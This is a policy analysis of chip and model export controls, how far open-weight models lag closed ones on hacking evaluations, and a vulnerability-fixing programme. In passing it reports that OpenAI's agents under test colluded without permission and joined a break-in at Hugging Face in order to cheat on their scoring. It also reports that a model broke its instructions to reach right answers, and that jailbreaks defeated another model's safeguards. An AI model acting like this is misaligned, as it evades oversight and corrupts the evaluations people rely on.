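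The narrowing also happened while Chinese developers could rent American chips abroad and distil American models, so it is weak evidence of what tight controls would do. This autumn is the first real test of such controls. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the companies, that Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer, is behind schedule on its next flagship model. One of these people blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* is equally bleak.

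These forecasts came from unnamed people only days after the rule took effect, and a struggling company may exaggerate its troubles. Z.AI also responded as the critics would predict, by releasing a smaller model that it says matches others three or four times its size. Still, the reports support the view that chips and access to American models hold Chinese developers back. Whether earlier controls widened or narrowed the gap is still disputed, but the view that controls don't work looks like the weaker one.

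Chip export controls are weak protection against dangerous models mainly because they act slowly and affect only future models. They do nothing about weights that Moonshot has already published, and little to stop a criminal who rents a few chips. They can also be hard to sustain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The administration had already relaxed its restrictions on that chip. But slowing rivals does help a control on one closed model. If Moonshot really needs an extra six months for each major model, such a control could stay useful for months longer.

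### The companies that build the models

Rules on a company's conduct apply to everything it builds, including models it never releases. A government might require a developer to keep its experiments contained, let employees report problems safely, record serious incidents and pay for a safety team that does not answer to the product team. Goemans and colleagues call this entity governance. Stricter forms require a company to register or get permission before it works on advanced models.

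The July break-in at Hugging Face, by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating, supports the case for broader controls. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the non-profit Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the agents' activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Redwood's summary of the findings, reports that around 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another without permission and that 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to find out how the test scored them so that they could cheat on it.

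Most of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model, and the publicly known GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The investigators studied 7 to 13 July, and at the start of that week the government was still approving GPT-5.6's customers one at a time. These approvals could protect the public from what customers did with the model, but they did not affect what OpenAI's own agents did during a test.

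The June order restricted internal use only by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models. An American engineer could have run a test like OpenAI's on Mythos 5 without violating the order.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. METR also wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, to find out what in the training or the setting led to the behaviour. METR says it has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. A regulator with such records could spot a dangerous pattern before the model reached any customer.

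The Hugging Face investigation also shows how much investigators depend on the access a developer grants them. OpenAI supplied the data and did not help fund the work, but its agreement with the investigators covered only the agents' behaviour. It excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into the systems and whether the planned repairs were adequate. A law could give investigators the right to ask about those things. Some American states have made a start. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and an Illinois bill passed in May require developers to report incidents.

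Rules for companies work badly when no single company is responsible. Once a developer has published its weights, thousands of people can build on them, and the developer's safety committee has no authority over those people. Goemans and colleagues also warn that audits can become a formality and that licences favour established companies. A large developer can hire people to fill in forms. The rules would have to give somebody the power to stop an experiment, because otherwise they might record the next break-in without preventing it.

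### Society's defences

If capable models will spread whatever governments do, it makes sense to prepare the things attackers would use them against. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and write that it "must become central". In November they set up a non-profit research organisation, STABL, partly to work out how to achieve this.

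Resilience is attractive because nobody has to predict which model will cause trouble. A hospital with offline backups can recover from an attack whether the attacker used Mythos 5, Kimi K3 or no AI, and it can recover just as well if an agent does the damage by accident. Screening can offer similar protection against dangers outside computing. Goemans and colleagues point out that under American policy, federally funded researchers are supposed to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check their orders, which makes it harder to turn a model's advice into a virus.

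The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls "societal resilience", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). That is a large sum for a field with few tested methods, and the foundation is tied to one of the companies that create the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues believe that the slow pace at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. The same reasoning suggests the main difficulty, which is that hospitals and power companies that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to defend themselves against it. The institutions at risk are not always slow to adopt AI, however. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks, so there is more to defend each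 year.

Schneier's proposal for a public option would change who decides which tradeoffs AI systems make. In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, another version of his June essay, he argues that an AI system today can have only two of three qualities: speed, intelligence and security, and that competing companies make this choice in secret. He wants public money to fund open-source models whose origins and biases anyone can examine, and harnesses that reach useful goals without giving the model so much power.

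An open public model is a good answer to Schneier's worry about models that satisfy a request in a harmful way, because outsiders could study the harness and correct it. It could also serve defenders whom companies turn away. But it is a poor answer to deliberate misuse, because an attacker could download a strong model and remove the safeguards. If the government keeps the model weak to prevent this, people who want the best model will keep buying from private companies. A closed public model would avoid the problem of removable safeguards, but it would give up much of the openness Schneier wants.

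### Slowing the trend itself

People who think the rise in capability is itself the danger can also try to stop it. In the best-known proposal, an open letter from March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. An international agreement would replace such a voluntary pause with a limit that applied to every country with large data centres.

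A pause fits the futility argument best of all the proposals, because if everyone observed it, no rival would catch up and the window would last as long as the pause. It would also cover models that companies use only internally. Kapoor and colleagues do not favour a pause as a general approach, but they agree that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They object to making the status quo the goal, because people then also lose benefits such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

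A pause would collapse if governments suspected each other of cheating, so inspectors would have to be able to verify it. Computing power is the natural thing to inspect, and outsiders can already find the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, the size of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that one data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. But a photograph of a cooling system doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to the building or reliable records from the chips. They would also need an inventory that includes smuggled chips.

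Any limit would also need constant revision. Suppose an agreement capped the number of operations in a training run. If training methods improve as fast as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a given number of operations will achieve what would have taken 2.8 times as many a year earlier. To keep the best permitted model from improving, negotiators would have to cut the cap each year to about a third of its previous level, which would bring it below a twentieth of the original after three years. Each cut would bring more data centres under inspection and would need the agreement of governments that had just invested in them.

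People would also keep improving existing models. Better harnesses and longer computing times need no new training run, so a pause on training would slow progress without stopping it. To control these gains, inspectors would have to monitor how customers use rented chips. Goemans and colleagues consider several ways of doing this, including identity checks on cloud customers and automatic alerts for unusual patterns of use, but find serious obstacles to all of them. Identity checks may conflict with privacy rules, and alerts may miss a search for software flaws if it uses too little computing power to stand out from ordinary business.

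Schneier doubts that governments would even reach the point of facing these technical problems. Graylin and Rosenwasser are more hopeful. The leading American laboratories used to say that they could not slow down because China would not, but Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China already reviews models before release and has discouraged its developers from buying H200 chips. Neither fact shows much willingness to stop, because a review does not pause development and, by their own account, China discouraged the purchases to create demand for Chinese chips. A country that is behind also has more to lose from a freeze than the leader does, unless it thinks the danger of continuing is greater than the disadvantage of staying behind.

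### Do these measures replace controls on single models?

The broader measures would take years to have their full effect, and a government may have only days. Suppose a developer releases a closed model on Monday, and testers discover on Wednesday that it can guide a novice through an attack on a power grid. Chip controls cannot help with a model that already exists. Company rules might have revealed the problem before release, but in this case they did not. The grid operator cannot rebuild its network in two days. The developer can switch the model off in an hour, and an official may need the power to make it do so.

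Goemans and colleagues report an objection to their own paper that supports keeping the power to control individual models. Most of the impressive results from harnesses, including Big Sleep, used a model at or near the frontier, so taking that model away still removes much of the ability. They reply that the abilities available to everyone keep improving, which lets more people do dangerous things even if the very best results still need the best model. This suggests that a control on one model will achieve less each year, but it doesn't justify giving up the power now.

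An open-weight model cannot be switched off, so only the broader measures are left. Chatham House recommends combining limits on training, restrictions on what users can ask advanced models to do, and checks on who reaches them through the cloud, because it expects people to get round any single control. An adversary can evade one of these fairly easily, but evading all of them at once takes much more effort.

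The layers would also make a model-level control easier to use well. In June, Commerce acted after one company reported a flaw in another company's model. If developers had to log incidents and let independent investigators see the records, officials would have better evidence about which model to stop. They might also learn of the danger before the company released the model, when stopping it would not cut off any customers.

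## How soon other models catch up with a controlled one

Most measurements made in 2026 put open-weight models between four and seven months behind the best closed ones. In December the UK's AISI reported that an open-weight model released about four and a half months after Mythos 5 matched it in simulated attacks.

### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, researchers usually take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that scored about as well, and count the months between the two releases. The result depends on the tests they choose. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one general index. Its *Open-weight models* found an average lag of around three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI put the lag at four months for January to May 2026. In May, the gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

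The average is much more reliable than any one pair of models. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6.

The June order was about hacking, so tests of hacking matter more here than a general index. In its July study, AISI gave 70 short tasks to two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and to older closed models. The tasks included breaking into websites and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, and eight needed at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June,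 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

AISI also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts this comparison less than the one based on short tasks because it has few ranges. A model may also stall because it lacks one particular skill or because it loses track of a long job, and the scores do not show which.

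AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on these results. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. CAISI, the American testing body, ran its own tests on GLM-5.2 and also found it as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was released six months before it.

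Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets a description of each flaw and has to turn it into an attack, scoring points for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. In the last stage, the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The American models reached this stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 reached it for none.

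Kimi K3 was also well behind on The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, in April, so open-weight models took only about three months to match that first success. By then the best closed models were succeeding in six or seven attempts out of ten. Someone who needs an attack to work only once may therefore have a substitute earlier than the average scores suggest.

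Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and it soon became the best open-weight model for hacking. On Epoch's cyber index, it matched the level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In the spring, Lyptus Research had estimated a similar lag of 5.7 months, based on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

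Open-weight models seem to catch up sooner on short tasks than on building exploits or carrying out long attacks. That would explain much of the difference between the estimates, because Epoch's cyber index relies mostly on tests of building exploits. An official worried about long attacks would also have reason to expect a catch-up time nearer the top of the range.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

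The July estimates could not show when an open-weight model would match Mythos 5, because the models AISI compared predated April's large jump in hacking ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the controlled model directly with an open-weight one.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to release the weights on 4 November, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. AISI confirms that the weights came out in November. The model is Kimi K3 with further post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model already trained on a huge body of text.

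AISI ran both models in the same harness, with standard hacking tools and no internet access. It switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it. Each attempt could use up to 200 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The completion figures come from *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) and *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

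| Range | Task | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Start inside a small company network that runs antivirus software, and complete a 23-step attack | 3 of 10 attempts; step 20 on average | 2 of 10 attempts; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | Start outside, with only a vulnerable website to attack and better-protected machines behind it | 1 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 attempts; step 21 at best |
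| Zero Energy | Take over a network with no planted route and no known weakness | 0 of 12 attempts | 0 of 12 attempts |

These numbers are too small to show which model is better. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. The average number of steps is firmer evidence that the models are close, because it uses every attempt, including the failures. AISI says it cannot rule out modest differences.

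Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any task, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. If so, the model still had enough hacking ability to match Mythos 5 on these ranges.

Each successful attack cost about $42. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If those cost about as much as successful ones, breaking into a network like Doing Life would cost around $140, which is still trivial for a criminal who hopes to collect a ransom.

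The ranges are easier than most real targets in some ways. Nobody defends them, there is no penalty for setting off an alarm, and both Doing Life networks contain a route that AISI planted. They also have no cloud services. AISI did not test the two models on building exploits, which was Kimi K3's weakest area in July. The comparison is good evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro can replace Mythos 5 for attacks on small, poorly watched networks, but it doesn't show that it can do so for writing new attacks on a browser.

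### The window for Mythos 5

For Mythos 5, the window opened on 12 June and closed at a different time for each kind of substitute.

GPT-5.5 had been on sale since 23 April. For finding flaws, it was probably close enough to Mythos 5 that the window was zero, as it was for the tasks in Amazon's report. It was a poorer substitute for Mythos 5 in building exploits and carrying out whole attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen sets of tests and puts Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the earlier trend (likely range 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 only two or three months ahead (likely range 1 to 5). Epoch expected Mythos 5 to be modestly better than Mythos Preview.

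OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached the public on 9 July. If it was an equal substitute, ordinary users would have had to wait 27 days for one, but Lutnick ended the control after 18. It is hard to tell whether it was equal. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai published scores of 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 83.8% for Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. But Epoch considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them.

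While the order was in force, OpenAI also improved a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which beat Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The developers of these closed rivals can all refuse requests or ban users, so an equally capable rival is an equal substitute only for users who can get past its safeguards.

An attacker who wanted an open-weight model had to wait longer. For some tasks, that wait may have ended at the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights were due. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the model for Anthropic and found that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and benefits when people think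 open-weight models are dangerous, but CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.3 still scored well below Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, at 54.4% against 78.0% in Z.ai's own figures.

For attacks on whole networks, the AISI comparison gives a clearer date. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available through Moonshot's service 133 days after the order took effect, and its weights were due for release 12 days later. So the wait was about 19 weeks for someone willing to send requests to Moonshot, where staff could in principle see them, and about 21 weeks for someone who wanted a private copy.

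Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* is listed at 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than a home computer can hold. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. An attacker who uses only a home computer may therefore wait months longer for a comparable model than one who rents chips.

Lutnick's order lasted 18 days, which is about 15% of a four-month lag and 8% of a seven-month lag. It covered about an eighth of the actual lag, which ended with the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. For the rest of that period, Anthropic kept the full abilities of Mythos 5 from most people by offering them only to approved organisations, as it had before the order. The government could take credit for the whole delay only if Anthropic would otherwise have opened Mythos 5 to everybody, and the company had given no sign that it would.

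The critics' forecasts from June were fairly accurate. Moussouris expected open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months, and on these ranges they did. Schneier's estimate of less than a year was also right. Stamos expected it to take about a year. Even the shortest period that Anthropic's Logan Graham gave in April, six months, was slightly too long, since Anthropic announced five months later that comparable models had "now arrived".

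### Counting from April or from June

AISI's gap of four and a half months is shorter than Epoch's six to seven, but the two may be consistent. Mythos 5 was only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. In the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. If Mythos Preview would also have done nearly as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges, closed models had reached roughly that level by April, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was six and a half months behind.

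AISI did not report running Mythos Preview on these ranges, so this is a guess, but it matters for planning. Defenders could have started preparing for such attacks in April, and those who waited for the June order lost two months. For a government deciding whether to restrict Mythos 5, the later date is the right one to use, because nothing can be delayed by a control before the control exists.

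### A steady gap at a rising level

AISI concluded in December that the gap had "broadly held" while openly available models became more capable. If the gap stays steady, a control on a closed model can keep delaying wide access to such capabilities by about the same number of months, but anyone may be able to do next year what closed models can do now.

How much ability a lag represents depends on how fast models are improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures this by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figure was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the best models' figure had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the trend applies equally to open and closed models, then

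length of task for closed model ÷ length of task for open model = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With a lag of four to seven months, the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight one can. In November 2025 AISI had thought the doubling time was eight months, and at that rate the same lags would mean tasks only 1.4 to 1.8 times as long. So a control that gains four months withholds more capability when progress is fast.

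If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year for both open-weight and closed models. Suppose the best open-weight model can do one hour of expert work today and the best closed model can do about two to three hours. A year later, the best open-weight model can do about six hours, more than the closed model could do at the start, although the lag between them has not changed.

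The doubling time is uncertain. AISI had timed human experts on only about a third of its tasks, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than the trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were an exception or the start of faster progress. Lyptus got a doubling time of 5.7 months from its own tasks.

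Open-weight models can already exploit browser flaws that defenders used to have time to patch, and a control on Mythos 5 would not prevent this. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this for six releases of Firefox. It produced exploits that work when the victim clicks once, at roughly $1,000 each.

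Closed models have also improved. A week before the Kimi comparison, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a network that security experts knew of no way into, in every run they completed. Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro managed it in 12 attempts. AISI had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the OpenAI models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, finding a way in took a different kind of ability from following a planted route.

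GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of them will match it between January and April 2027. Martin quotes a similar forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. A control on a model like GPT-6 Astra could therefore withhold more dangerous capabilities than the June order did, for about as long.

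### What could make the estimates wrong

Testers probably get less out of open-weight models than a determined attacker would. AISI says it did not tune its July setup for these models and likely underestimated them slightly. A better setup can make a large difference. Lyptus found that raising GPT-5.3-Codex's token limit from two million to ten million increased the length of the tasks it could handle from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

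Testers also tend to give each model the same number of tokens, while an attacker budgets in money. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The difference was much bigger between Opus 4.5 ($12.50) and V4-Pro ($0.28). For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make more than 40 with V4-Pro. Repeated attempts help most with tasks that a model sometimes solves, so at equal cost the lag may be shorter than these studies suggest.

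AISI and CAISI switch off closed models' safeguards to measure the most the models can do, but the public does not get those versions. In practice, most would-be attackers choose between a somewhat weaker open-weight model that refuses nothing and a stronger closed model that blocks much of what they ask. The open-weight model may therefore be more useful to them well before it is as capable as the closed one.

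Unreleased models bias the estimates the other way. AISI and Epoch count from release dates, but developers may have a model for months before releasing it, and they never release some models. Closed developers' real lead is therefore longer than the measured one. This matters for judging who is ahead, but it hardly changes the window, because outsiders could not have used an unreleased model.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, scoring 84.5% by Z.ai's figures, but was more than 20 points behind it on ExploitBench. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as rivalling Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working independently, while AISI and CAISI found that its hacking ability was at the level of models from February. Both could be true, since they concern different abilities.

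Mythos Preview also had two versions. Epoch found that the early one was very close to GPT-5.5, and some people who called the two models equal were using results from that version. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better at building exploits. This explains part of the disagreement about whether Mythos was exceptional.

High scores can also come from cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks, but that in separate tests it broke its instructions to get the right answers. An attacker does not mind if a model breaks rules, but a shortcut that exists only in a test does not help against a real target.

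A subtler bias comes from measuring the lag by the first model to pass a certain score. *How far behind are open models?*, an essay on methods for estimating the gap, points out that the first model to pass often does so partly by luck. If researchers test more closed models than open ones, the closed models get more chances to pass early, and the lag looks longer than it is.

The same essay discusses which date a measured gap belongs to. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, which could describe either how far ahead OpenAI was in September 2024 or how far behind DeepSeek was in January 2025. An official considering a control needs to know how long the newest model will stay ahead, and nobody can measure that until another model has matched it. Past lags are the best guide, but AISI warned in July that its results did not show whether open-weight models would repeat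 the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Kimi K3.1 Pro made that jump on the new ranges within about three months of the warning.

### Reproducing Mythos' results with weaker models

A better harness can also make another model a substitute for the controlled one, which the comparisons of single models mostly don't account for. The best-known evidence is that AISLE used small models to find a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

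AISLE's tests reproduced the discovery of a known flaw. That is easier than finding a new one, because the experimenters know when to stop looking and which warning is correct. If a scanner flags the right line along with a thousand harmless ones, somebody still has to sort through them. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lies largely in this sorting. It raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, partly because it could write an exploit to check whether a flaw was real.

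Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support the view that older models were already good at finding flaws. Its maintainers had run several AI scanners on the code before Mythos Preview analyzed it, found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl's code is among the most heavily checked in the world, so there may have been little left to find. The difference might be bigger in other software.

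AISLE claimed in June that its system was outperforming Mythos in several tests, Axios reported. The company sells that system, so outsiders would need to repeat the tests before anyone relied on the claim. No small model turned a discovery into a working attack in AISLE's published replications. The Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 comes closer, but the published fix revealed where to look, and GLM-5.3 is one of the strongest open-weight models, not a small one.

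Better harnesses have therefore probably shortened the window for finding flaws much more than the window for turning them into attacks.

### Whether the followers depend on the leader

A control might itself lengthen the lag if other developers advance partly by distilling the leading model, since losing access to it could slow them down. The US government believes that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes a White House memorandum from April saying that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on some tests.

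Kimi K3's results in July fit that description. It was close to the best American models on many general tests but far behind at building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that one reason is that Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about attacking computers. A developer who trained a model on Claude's answers would therefore collect very few answers to such requests, and the new model could learn Claude's general skills without its ability to write exploits. The reported delay to Z.ai's next flagship model also suggests that access matters.

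The evidence against dependence has grown since then. Lebovic argued in April that the White House's description no longer consistently held, and gave the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. The company's next models improved quickly. In a statement quoted by SemiAnalysis, Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". It says the model's hacking skills emerged as it got better at programming. Post-training also took Moonshot from Kimi K3 to a match for Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges in about three months.

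This does not rule out distillation, because post-training is when a developer would use another model's answers. But Moonshot could not easily have copied attack skills from Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use, or from Fable 5, which routed such requests to an older model. It seems more likely that the Chinese developers made their models good at long programming tasks, with or without distillation, and that the models became good at hacking as a result. If so, blocking questions about hacking will not keep the ability from spreading. To do that, a developer would have to stop others from copying its model's ordinary programming work.

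The dates also limit what the June order could have done. Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, for three days before the order and about two weeks after it, so Moonshot can hardly have built much of Kimi K3 from Fable 5's answers. But Fable 5 had been back for almost four months when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. If Moonshot was learning from Fable 5 during those months, a control that lasted through the summer might have delayed Kimi K3.1 Pro.

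Even then, Moonshot could have turned to GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 also had its own safeguard against distillation, so a government order would have added protection only where that safeguard failed. To slow the followers noticeably, officials would probably have to spend many months protecting every closed model worth copying, whereas this order applied to only one developer for 18 days.

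## What the delay was used for, and what the control cost

Defenders had extra time in 2026 because Anthropic decided in April to give Mythos Preview only to its partners in Project Glasswing, and because the Commerce Department issued an 18-day order in June. Most of the evidence about how people use a delay comes from Glasswing, which was 66 days old when Lutnick's letter arrived. That evidence shows what a developer can achieve by letting defenders use a model first. It does not support the order, which took Mythos 5 away from those defenders.

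### What the Glasswing partners found and fixed

Glasswing began with about 50 partners, mostly makers of software that much of the internet relies on. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

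The latest total is far higher. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives Anthropic's October figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of these were serious. Only some partners answered Anthropic's survey, and the company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That extrapolation is risky because partners who had found many flaws may have been more likely to reply.

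The 129,000 figure counts the flaws that partners found, whether or not they fixed them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the programme, points out that outsiders cannot see what companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair in their own products. There are some indirect signs of repair. By May a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before, according to Anthropic.

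Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that version 150 of the Firefox browser fixed 271 bugs found by the model. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from a usual 20 to 30 a month in 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

Roughly 300 of Mozilla's 423 fixes in April came from Mythos Preview, and the rest from outside reports, other models and older methods. Mozilla's earlier work also helped. It had already built a harness around an older public model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its monthly fixes had risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March. It could then swap in the better model. A company that had waited for access before building its harness would probably have achieved less in the same weeks.

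It is harder to say how much safer the fixes made Firefox users, because Mozilla assumes that any high-severity bug might be exploitable and does not build an attack to check. An attacker also usually has to combine several such bugs to take over the browser. Mozilla found that the models often tried to break out through a route that its engineers had closed with a single design change, and that they failed each time. The engineers valued this result more than the additional bug fixes.

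Firefox was still receiving many fixes in the autumn. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports 167 security patches in Firefox 159, released in late October. But *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each memory bug it finds itself, instead of grouping them as it used to. The number of notices would therefore have risen even if Mozilla had found no more bugs than before.

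### The backlog in open-source software

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of them volunteers. Outsiders can follow this work from discovery to repair because Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard. The table compares the November totals with the May totals, which come from Anthropic's update and the Cloud Security Alliance.

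| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the reports already waiting, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong and others describe bugs that maintainers have good reason not to fix. But it is still too large for a few more months of restricted access to have cleared it.

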